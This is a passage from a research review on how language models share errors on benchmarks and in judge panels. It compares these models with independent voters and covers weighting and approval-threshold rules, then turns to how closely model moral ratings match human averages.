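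The share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23% on some questions to 100% on others, with no clear clustering in between. Random choice among the nine wrong options would have produced about 23%. When nearly all the models chose the same option, the question or its answer key was usually flawed, as described earlier.

Bradley also found that every pair of models matched on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The median z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance, was 13. Z-scores grow with the number of questions, and a typical pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, so a z-score of 13 means they matched only about 6 percentage points more often than chance. Kim and colleagues found an excess of nearly 30 points on what appears to be the same test. The studies used different models and may have prompted them differently,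 but the reason for the gap is unclear. The 42% is therefore best read as a result for one leaderboard rather than for language models in general.

### Why stronger models look more alike

Goel and colleagues looked more closely at the link between accuracy and shared error in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two of its tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in the same band from different developers. CAPA, which already adjusts for accuracy, still rose clearly from the weakest band to the strongest.

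These findings are only partly independent of one another, because Kim's larger data set, Bradley's data and half of Goel's evidence all appear to come from MMLU-Pro. A peculiarity of that test could show up in all three.

Agreement can also rise with accuracy even if models don't become more alike. As models improve, they stop missing straightforward questions, and a larger share of their remaining errors comes from trick questions. As an invented example, suppose models err independently on any given question of a four-option test. Straightforward questions make up 80% of the test, and wrong answers to them are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The other 20% are trick questions, on which two wrong answers match 90% of the time.

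| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions missed | 40% | 5% |
| Trick questions missed | 60% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 88% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 54% | 87% |

Agreement on errors rises by 33 points, although the strong models are no more attracted to the decoys than the weak ones. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But hard questions are not necessarily trick questions, and models may miss them because they lack the information to answer and rate all the options as equally plausible.

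Faulty answer keys also make models' errors look more alike. If 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, two unrelated models that are each right 85% of the time and spread their wrong answers evenly will seem to make the same mistake on 60% of the questions where both are marked wrong. That is also Helm's average. Kim's and Goel's findings show that a crowd of strong models will share many of its remaining errors on tests like these, but they are much weaker evidence that the models themselves are converging.

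### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested whether voting helps when errors are shared. Fifteen models from twelve providers answered 305 four-option questions without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help.

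The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, and the majority beat eleven of them. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained nearly ten points on average by polling them all instead of picking one at random. But the majority was still far less accurate than what the theorem predicts for independent voters with these accuracies, who would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

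The paper also emphasizes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. It infers that the collective "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule for combining votes can recover it. But if fifteen models picked options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% figure is not evidence of hidden knowledge. How often a sizeable minority of the models was right when the majority was wrong would better indicate how much a better rule could gain.

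The 87% rate at which failing models chose the same wrong option is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give a formula for it. It may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question missed by only one model would count as 100%, and two failing models guessing at random would average 67%. The figure then couldn't be compared directly with Kim's 60%, for which the random baseline is 33%. Wrong answers certainly clustered on this exam, but it is hard to say how strongly.

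The paper is more helpful on why nearly every model missed certain questions. All fifteen models answered the same 95 questions correctly and the same five incorrectly. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and one on a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A good Colombian lawyer might have missed these four too under the same conditions. On two others, the correct answer was "both" or "none" and the models preferred a concrete option, which looks more like a shared weakness.

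When the researchers grouped models by how often they chose the same option, strong models clustered together regardless of who made them. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took this as a sign that shared competence matters more than shared training. But accuracy alone would produce the same clusters, even among independent models.

### Other tests from 2026

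Tieman and Markou ran the broadest of the recent audits. They gave ten tests to 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, and had each model answer every question five times. The tests ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Their baseline, described earlier, uses the other models' answers to each question to account for tempting wrong options.

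After this correction, the average excess was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most a pair could agree. If chance predicted that two models would make the same mistake in 5% of the cases where at least one is wrong, an excess of 0.14 would raise this to 18%. Tempting options therefore don't explain all the agreement, though some of the rest may come from questions that all models find hard.

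*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked fifteen small models for rough numerical estimates, with no answer options to choose from. It averaged each model's errors on each question over repeated attempts, then correlated these averages between models. The correlation was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other models. Shared errors are therefore not just a product of the multiple-choice format, at least for small models.

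The multiple-choice format does add some patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, which could happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. This preference depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

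A preference for certain answer letters probably doesn't explain the behaviour of stronger models. When Bradley questioned GPT-4o repeatedly with the options shuffled, its choices were spread much more evenly across positions than across answers. Its errors therefore depended more on the content of the wrong options than on where they appeared in the list.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them (5.7%). If the models erred independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong on 49% of the questions to produce that many unanimous errors. But models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must all give the same answer, so the 172 cases show that the models fail on the same questions without showing that they share a particular misconception.

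### Open-ended answers

Many requests to language models have no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studies such requests with prompts that allow many different replies. It compares answers both across repeated runs of one model and between different models. Tieman and Markou summarise its finding as substantial similarity in meaning across models.

Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with 100 of the same prompts and their own selection of 38 models, collecting 50 answers per prompt from each. They used a separate program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, depending on the pair, while repeated answers from a single model averaged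 0.80. Answers from the most similar pairs of models were therefore more alike than repeated answers from one typical model. For example, GPT-4o-mini and a model from the Granite family both built a joke around the same peanut pun.

Whether these scores are high is hard to judge without human answers to the same prompts, since any two replies to a request for a pun will have something in common. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' responses resemble each other much more than people's do.

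Tieman and Markou compared how similarly pairs of models answered the open-ended prompts with how often they shared errors on the ten exams, and found no clear relationship. The excess of shared errors was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant pairs. Choosing a panel of models for the variety of their writing would therefore not necessarily make their mistakes more varied.

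They had more success with a measure based on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. For texts x and y, the distance is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

where C is the compressed length and xy is one text followed by the other. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that scrambled versions of the texts would also produce, which leaves differences in how the writing is ordered. On this adjusted measure, the excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

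The result suggests that one could pick less correlated models without an answer key, but it is fragile. Without the scrambling adjustment, the relationship reverses, and more distant pairs share slightly more errors. The correlation also varies from −0.03 to −0.14 depending on how one adjusts for accuracy. When the researchers also allowed for similarity in meaning, the average correlation reached −0.22, but the relationship was statistically clear on only four of the ten exams. They have not yet tested whether panels chosen this way make better decisions.

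### Explanations for shared errors

The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. If the answer key is wrong, the crowd doesn't need fixing. If the models learned the same false claim from the web, adding a model trained on different text might help. If a question would mislead any competent reader, adding human experts to the crowd may not help.

Overlapping training text is the most familiar explanation for shared errors, but leaderboards can hardly test it because they don't record what each model was trained on. Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of the same base model, so they share its pretraining text, but they also share its architecture and started from the same parameters. Comparing them with unrelated models therefore can't isolate the effect of the text. For the same reason, much of the 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to shared architecture may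 come from models being derived from the same base model.

Models can also inherit mistakes by training on other models' outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep out the effects of such training, but a developer can still train on a rival's outputs. If this practice were making all new models more alike, newer models might share more errors, but Kim's regressions show little sign of this. On Hugging Face, a model's generation adds only about 0.3 points per standard deviation. In a separate test in which models rated résumés, being a company's latest model made no significant difference. But these regressions also adjust for accuracy, and because newer models tend to be more accurate, the adjustment could hide such a trend.

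The one direct clue that similar preference tuning contributes to shared errors comes from Goel and colleagues. They found that the rise in similarity with accuracy was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. This is consistent with companies rewarding similar answers, but it doesn't establish that they do, because tuning also changes how confident models are and whether they follow the test's format, and either could affect measured similarity. Leaderboards could help test the idea, because they list some models both before and after tuning. If tuning makes errors converge, the tuned versions of two unrelated models should share more errors than the untuned versions do.

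A shared architecture probably plays a smaller part. Most of the models use some version of the transformer design, so leaderboards include few other designs to compare. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues studied Mamba models, which have a different design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to increase diversity.

Misleading questions and faulty answer keys are easier to investigate. Experts can check the keys by hand, and researchers can test people on the same questions to see which wrong options both people and models choose. Human answers would be the best addition to the Hugging Face and Helm data. Tieman and Markou's correction is only a partial substitute, because it also removes shared false beliefs.

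Leaderboard data can therefore show that related models share more errors than unrelated ones, and that unrelated ones still share many. With extra checking, the data can also help separate bad questions from real mistakes. The data cannot show how many of the remaining shared errors come from common web text, training on other models' outputs or similar tuning, because a company makes these choices together and discloses few of them.

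None of these audits varies the training text directly. Researchers could do this by training small models from scratch with the same architecture, giving some pairs the same text and others two halves of a large collection with no documents in common. If pairs trained on different halves gave the same wrong answers just as often as pairs trained on the same text, shared documents would not be the cause. But common misconceptions appear all over the web, so both halves would contain many of them. To address this, researchers could add a set of false claims to only one half for some pairs and to both halves for others. Comparing how often each kind of pair repeats the claims together would show how readily models make the same mistake after reading the same false claim.

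## Panels of model judges compared with independent voters

Companies and researchers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. A single judge's quirks affect every grade it gives, so some use a panel of different models and combine their verdicts. Benchmark audits can show that models share errors, but measuring how much those errors reduce a panel's accuracy requires having the panel vote.

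In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families as judges. They found that the panel did better than a single large judge on six datasets. The same year, Lefort and colleagues applied Condorcet's theorem to groups of models that classified the sentiment of texts. According to Kohli, they found only a marginal improvement, as one would expect if the models' errors were not independent.

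### Nine judges, three collections of questions

Kohli's own experiment measures how far a panel falls short of independence. His nine judges came from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. The most common label among 100 people counted as correct.

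On MNLI, the nine judges had error rates between 28% and 36%. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

Kohli then simulated how the same judges would have done if they had voted independently. For each judge, he counted how often it gave each label when the correct label was, for example, "contradicts", with separate counts for items on which people largely agreed, partly agreed and widely disagreed. A program drew nine independent votes at random from these frequencies and took the most common label, repeating this 10,000 times for every item. He also ran the procedure on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers to a request.

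| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The MNLI judges are right 67.5% of the time on average. If they chose between two answers, nine independent voters of that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 87% of the time. The prediction is higher, at 94%, because MNLI has three labels, so the wrong votes can split between two of them and the correct label can win with only four votes.

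The judges' unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than those of independent judges would have been. All nine gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli estimates that independent judges who all agreed would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The nine judges also agreed far more often than independent judges would have. If each had erred independently and with the same probability on every item, all nine would have been right on about 29 items instead of 290. They would almost never have all been wrong, but this happened on 51 items.

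### Items without a clear answer

If the first sentence is "A man holds a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A musician is performing", some people will say that the second follows from the first, and others that it is merely likely. Kohli's collections contain many such items. In the MNLI sample, at least 80% of people agreed on a label for fewer than a fifth of the items.

Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the label that counted as correct. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these answers are arguably not errors, and counting them as errors makes the 22-point gap on MNLI look worse than it is.

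The judges' errors were still correlated on items with clear human majorities and on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a poll, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation. Kohli notes that the gap in percentage points between the real and simulated panels shrinks as accuracy rises. The ratio of their errors does not shrink, since the real panel made about 4.7 times as many errors as the simulated one on MNLI and about 15 times as many on RewardBench.

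Like Kohli's shuffling test, the simulation accounts for difficulty only in three broad bands of human disagreement, so the 94% benchmark is too high. The 22-point deficit therefore includes the effect of shared difficulty as well as any habits of judgment the models have in common, which weakens Kohli's claim that the deficit is specific to language models.

He bases that claim on the comparison with people, which is biased in their favour, as explained earlier. The gap also varies between tests. On MNLI, ten people were worth 5.8 effective votes, more than two and a half times as many as the models, but on AlphaNLI the gap was narrower, with 4.0 for people and 2.5 for the models.

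### Panels that did better than every member

Other panels have beaten their best member with hardly more effective votes than Kohli's panel had. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels on 12,726 artificial product descriptions in four languages. A program wrote each description so that a claim about the product, such as its colour, would be correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models then judged the claims, each with three different prompts, for a total of 21 judges.

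The majority vote of the 21 judges was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average judge. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A majority of 21 independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never be wrong, so this panel also fell well short of the theorem's prediction, although its judges were more accurate to begin with.

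The reference labels are flawed because an expert decided only the 1,416 cases in which the panel's majority disagreed with the label the program had intended. The researchers accepted the other 88.9% of labels without review, so the panel was right by definition. An audit of 400 of these unreviewed labels overturned 12, all in cases where the judges had been divided. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.1% of the final labels are wrong. On each of those items, the panel gets credit for a mistake, and any judge that correctly dissented is marked wrong.

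Without the undeserved credit, the panel's accuracy falls to about 93.1%. If the best judge was right on half of the items that the panel and the program both got wrong, and shared the panel's mistake on the other half, its accuracy stays at 92.1% and the panel's lead shrinks from three points to one. To match the panel, the judge would have to be right on about three quarters of those items, which is possible. But a second annotator overturned only five of the 400 cases, and at that rate the panel stays ahead however the best judge answered on those items. So the panel probably did beat all its members, but by less than the reported three points.

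The three classifiers for city council meetings are a weaker case. Their majority vote scored 87.7%, clearly beating two of the classifiers, but it beat the best one by only about 18 of 1,761 speakers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports that this last difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The paper describes the classifiers' errors as complementary and cites Condorcet in support of the vote. But its precision and recall figures imply a mean error correlation of about 0.53, so the three classifiers count as roughly one and a half independent votes.

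### Average member, best member, outside judge

Kohli's panel looks useless and Scarinci's looks excellent partly because panels can be compared with different baselines. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, whereas he compares his with the best one. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) instead describe Verga's comparison as one between a panel of small models and a single large judge. A panel could outperform that large judge without being any better than its own best member.

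Kohli's panel does fairly well against its average member, beating it by 4.5 percentage points in accuracy on MNLI. It also beat eight of the nine judges there by more than a point or so, and narrowly beat the ninth. The best judge is a fair comparison only if it can be identified beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, which poses the same kind of question as SNLI. Someone who had picked Claude for its SNLI results would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel.

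Still, Claude led the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI, and a few hundred labelled items would probably reveal a difference that large. When labels exist for material like that of the real task, it makes sense to test the judges individually first. A panel makes more sense when there are no labels or the material keeps changing.

The choice of comparison doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. Scarinci's panel removed about 60% of the average judge's errors, while Kohli's removed about 14% on MNLI. The effective number of votes is nearly the same in both studies, at 2.6 and 2.2, which supports the earlier warning that this number does not determine how often a majority is right. A majority vote corrects an error only when most judges avoid it, however correlated their errors are on average. Most of Scarinci's product descriptions had a clear answer that the majority of judges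 could find, but on Kohli's ambiguous sentences the majority often chose the "wrong" answer.

### Giving some judges more weight

Kohli tried three ways of giving better judges more weight. Dawid–Skene estimation, a method from 1979, needs no labelled answers. It starts from provisional answers, estimates how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, revises the answers accordingly, and repeats until the answers stop changing. The other two need labels. One weights each judge by its measured accuracy, and the other uses a technique from investment portfolios to give less weight to judges whose errors coincide with those of the rest. The table also includes simply following the best judge.

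| Change in accuracy from a plain majority, in points | Labels needed | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | no | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy weights | yes | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correlation-based weights | yes | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Following the best judge | yes | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Kohli's own results contradict his conclusion that "no weighting scheme can extract a third independent perspective" from so few effective votes. Following only the best judge is a weighting scheme that gives one judge all the weight, and on SNLI it closed almost half of the gap between the majority and the simulated independent panel. The effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average, so it doesn't limit what unequal weights can achieve.

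The accuracy weights were also a very weak test. If the weights are the judges' accuracies, as Kohli's description suggests, they range from 0.64 to 0.72 on MNLI. The five weakest judges then have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest 2.78, so a five-to-four majority always wins. Weights this similar can only break ties. On MNLI there were 11 ties, and the weights gained 0.2 points, or two items. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, nine judges choosing between two answers cannot tie, so the weights changed nothing.

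Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive better weights for judges who err independently once the correct answer is fixed. When there are K options and a judge is right with probability x, its Optimal Weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, this is the log-odds weight from the beginning of this report. With four options, a judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.30, one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.95, and one that guesses at random gets zero.

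The formula requires each judge's accuracy, which normally has to be calculated from labelled answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often the judges agree. Some of their estimates use a second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, which can also choose answers by itself. For each option, it calculates the number of votes expected if every judge had answered differently, then picks the option whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

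In an example from the paper, two of four judges are always right, and the other two guess between A and B. If the reliable judges vote A and the guessers vote B, a plain majority vote is tied. But the reliable judges always agree, so a vote for B from either one would predict a vote for B from the other. Under the rule, the expected votes are therefore 1.67 for A and 2.33 for B. Each answer got two votes, so A, the correct answer, wins because it got more votes than expected.

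The rule identifies good judges by their agreement, so shared errors can lead it to the wrong answer. Suppose two copies of one model that guesses replace the two reliable judges, and two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time replace the guessers. If the copies vote A and the good judges vote B, the expected number of votes for A under the rule is 1.88, and it again picks A, even though B is correct in nearly 99% of such cases. Dawid–Skene estimation has the same weakness, which may be why it did worse than a plain majority on MNLI.

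Ai and colleagues report modest but consistent gains in practice. They used four fairly strong models from different families on UltraFeedback, where the task is to pick the better of two replies; the multiple-choice test MMLU; and ARMMAN, where the task is to predict which women will drop out of a maternal health phone programme.

| Test | Plain majority | Optimal Weight, without labels | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Best single model |
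|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.26% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.37% | 90.01% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote in nearly all of the 48 combinations of models and datasets tested. The paper treats comparison with the best single model as unfair, since identifying that model requires labels, but the weighted vote still beat it on two of the three datasets.

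Much of the gain from weights probably comes from breaking ties. With two options and four judges of similar accuracy, no judge can outweigh the other three, so weights matter only when the vote is two against two and a plain majority would have to pick at random. A panel of three or five similar judges would have no ties, and Kohli's nine judges gained almost nothing from weights for the same reason.

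Adding four weaker models from the same families also lowered the accuracy of the weighted vote on all three datasets, for example from 73.66% to 72.44% on UltraFeedback. If the judges erred independently and the weights were correct, extra votes could never lower accuracy. Either the estimated accuracies were wrong or the related models' shared errors skewed the vote, or quite possibly both.

### Choosing judges and varying their prompts

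Another approach is to change which models are on the panel. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. For correlated errors, they choose each new model for the information it adds about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already on the panel. This rule gave the best panel on the medical statements, but it requires labelled data.

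Their analysis also explains why the more obvious rule, which rewards accuracy and penalises overlap, did worse. When the pattern of errors doesn't depend on whether the correct answer is true or false, the information a new model adds equals what its answer alone reveals about the truth, minus the overlap between its answers and the panel's, plus the overlap between its errors and the panel's. The obvious rule omits the last term. Two accurate models overlap a great deal because they are both right, and without that term the rule penalises them for agreeing on correct answers.

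Removing a judge can help too. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges from Kohli's nine-judge panel made it more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude's. But Kohli used the same items to compare the nine removals and to measure their gains, and the confidence interval for the largest gain barely excludes zero. Choosing which judge to remove also requires labelled items, preferably different ones from those used for the final score.

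Picking judges from different companies is easier because it needs no labels, but the company name is a poor guide to which judges make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was 0.44 for the two pairs from the same company and 0.39 for all the others, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. This comparison is weak evidence because only two pairs shared a company. Scarinci and colleagues report a larger difference, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, but each of their families is a single model with three prompts. Their result therefore shows that different models make less similar errors than one model does when the prompt changes.

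Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Extra prompts did help somewhat, since a single judge averaged 88.0%. Giving all seven models three prompts instead of one raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%, but the full panel's majority helped determine the labels, which must have inflated its measured accuracy.

Kohli varied the prompts differently, changing the instructions for all nine judges at once. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses words) each left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94 and reduced accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes one model's wrong answers coincide more often may therefore also apply across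 different models. None of these tests gave judges on the same panel different prompts, which is more likely to reduce correlation.

Sampling one judge repeatedly is cheaper still but barely helps. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, took three samples per item from each of 28 models. The median latent correlation between samples from the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples reduced the expected loss by only 0.001 on average.

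### When a judge breaks down

Technical failures can also distort a panel's score. Many judges score several qualities numerically, such as helpfulness and correctness, and Verga's panel, as Acharya and colleagues describe it, reports the mean of its judges' scores. If a judge's output is malformed, the software may record zeros. If two judges give an answer 4 points and the third judge's score is recorded as 0, the mean is 2.7. In Acharya's data, such zeros occurred in up to 33% of cases for the smallest judge on one set of multilingual prompts, though the average over all 13 judges was 3.4% on one benchmark and 0.6% on another.

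Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single quality, this is the ordinary median, which is 4 in the example. With several qualities, each judge's scores form one point, so the method can discount a judge whose combination of scores is odd even if each score looks plausible by itself. It needs no labels and no estimate of how often judges fail.

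The geometric median's advantage over the mean is largest when the failures are extreme. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the judges' scores. When a corrupted judge gave odd combinations of scores, the geometric median reduced error by about 19% relative to the mean. When corrupted scores could be extremely large, it reduced error by orders of magnitude, because a single enormous score can badly distort a mean. The paper acknowledges that the mean is the better choice under ordinary random noise.

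Robust rules such as the median protect a panel from a minority of judges with unusual scores, but they don't help with errors that most of the judges share. Suppose a reply deserves 2 points, and two of three judges give it 5 because they like its flattering tone, while the third gives it 2. The mean is 4, and the median is 5 because the one correct score has no effect on it.

### How many approvals to require

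All the rules so far treat every mistake as equally costly. In practice, a panel that checks computer code before release might do more harm by passing a faulty program than by rejecting a sound one. Li and Hai study rules that accept a case only if at least k of n judges approve it. They measure the loss as

$$R = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\,\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

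where κ reflects how common bad cases are and how much it costs to accept one. Take five independent judges, each of whom approves 80% of good cases and 25% of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
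| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A majority is best when κ is 1, and four approvals are best when κ is 4. Correlation changes the figures in the middle columns, so it can change which threshold is best.

The researchers collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: verifying factual claims, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code and spotting plausible misconceptions. For openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. At 75% accuracy, this would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.38, close to Kohli's figure. Li and Hai fitted the thresholds to half of the labelled items and tested them on the other half, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4.

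A plain majority had an average loss of 60.25 (after multiplying by 100). Thresholds that accounted for the loss from each kind of error, but assumed that judges err independently, reduced this to 52.50. Adding the measured error patterns, with separate correlations for good and bad cases, reduced it to 50.77. This last gain of 1.73 is statistically significant (interval 0.68 to 2.33) but is less than a fifth of the total improvement. Most of the gain from Douven's learned weights in forecasting likewise came from something simpler than diversity. Someone who has labelled cases and knows the loss from each kind of error would get most of the benefit by counting how often each judge approves good and bad cases, without estimating any correlations.

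The error patterns matter more for interpreting a unanimous vote. Li and Hai show that if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote. In an extreme example, the five judges in the table still vote independently on good cases but all give the same verdict on each bad case, approving 25% of them. Exactly four approvals then prove that a case is good, because the judges never split on a bad one. Five approvals occur for 33% of good cases and 25% of bad ones, so they are only weak evidence that a case is good.

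## Surveys: how closely models match majority moral judgment

The majority human answer is usually the only reference label for a moral question, so researchers give models questions that people have already answered and measure how well the models match the majority. The results range from nearly perfect to poor, largely because researchers define a match differently and some questions divide people far more than others.

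### One model as an aggregate of many judges

A single model may already approximate a poll of the people who wrote its training text. Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. Suppose 60% of the people who write about a certain lie condemn it and 40% defend it. A model that had learned this perfectly would condemn the lie in 60% of its continuations. Its most common answer would match the writers' majority verdict, and the mix of its answers would show how divided they were. A second model that learned from the same text would mostly reflect the same writers' judgments.

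The text that language models learn from overrepresents people who write often and leaves out people who never write. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues wrote in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) that models are likely to be most accurate about Western English speakers and can't model societies missing from their training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Even within the United States, they report, most models fail to represent people over 65 and the highly religious. Judgments collected deliberately can also come from a skewed sample. The developers of a moral model called Delphi trained it on 1.75 million human judgments, but most of these came from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

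Preference tuning then changes how often a model gives each answer. If raters prefer the answer that condemns the lie, a model earns the most approval by condemning it every time, not 60% of the time. Tuning can therefore remove the minority verdict while keeping the majority one. It can also change whose views the model reflects. Dillion and colleagues cite findings that GPT models overrepresent the views of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people, while some models without this tuning are closer to the views of moderate, poorer and Protestant or Catholic people.

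### A correlation of 0.95

Dillion and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention by reporting a correlation of 0.95 between the moral ratings of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and average human ratings. They showed the model 16 example scenarios and then had it rate 464 others, which ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The scenarios and human ratings came from five published psychology papers. For one of the five sets of scenarios, the researchers could separate the human raters by age and gender, and the correlation was above 0.93 in every group. They called the result "just one anecdote" and concluded that models might supplement human participants but would probably never fully replace them. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in various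 ways.

The model's agreement with people could be due to contamination, because its training text may have included the published scenarios. Dillion and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the model had not simply memorised them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, were not convinced. They chose 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each that used nearly the same words but meant something different. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "to shave him". They collected ratings from four models and from 374 people in the United States, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded scenarios. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments.

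| Correlation with average human ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reworded | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The first row confirms the earlier result with new raters and newer models, but it is less impressive than it looks because none of the original acts had an average human rating near the middle of the scale. On a scale from −4 to +4, the averages were between −3.5 and −1.9 for 14 of the acts and between +2.4 and +3.4 for the other 16. A program that gave every good act +4 and every bad one −4 would correlate with the human averages at 0.99, as well as the best models did.

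GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at about 0.56 among the 14 bad acts and about −0.1 among the 16 good ones. These figures are imprecise because the groups are small and the ratings within each are similar, but there is little sign that the model ranked the good acts as people did. The full set of 464 scenarios may contain more borderline cases. Still, a model could achieve a high overall correlation on items like these without having memorised people's ratings, simply by rating acts like shaking a baby as bad and acts like returning a lost briefcase as good.

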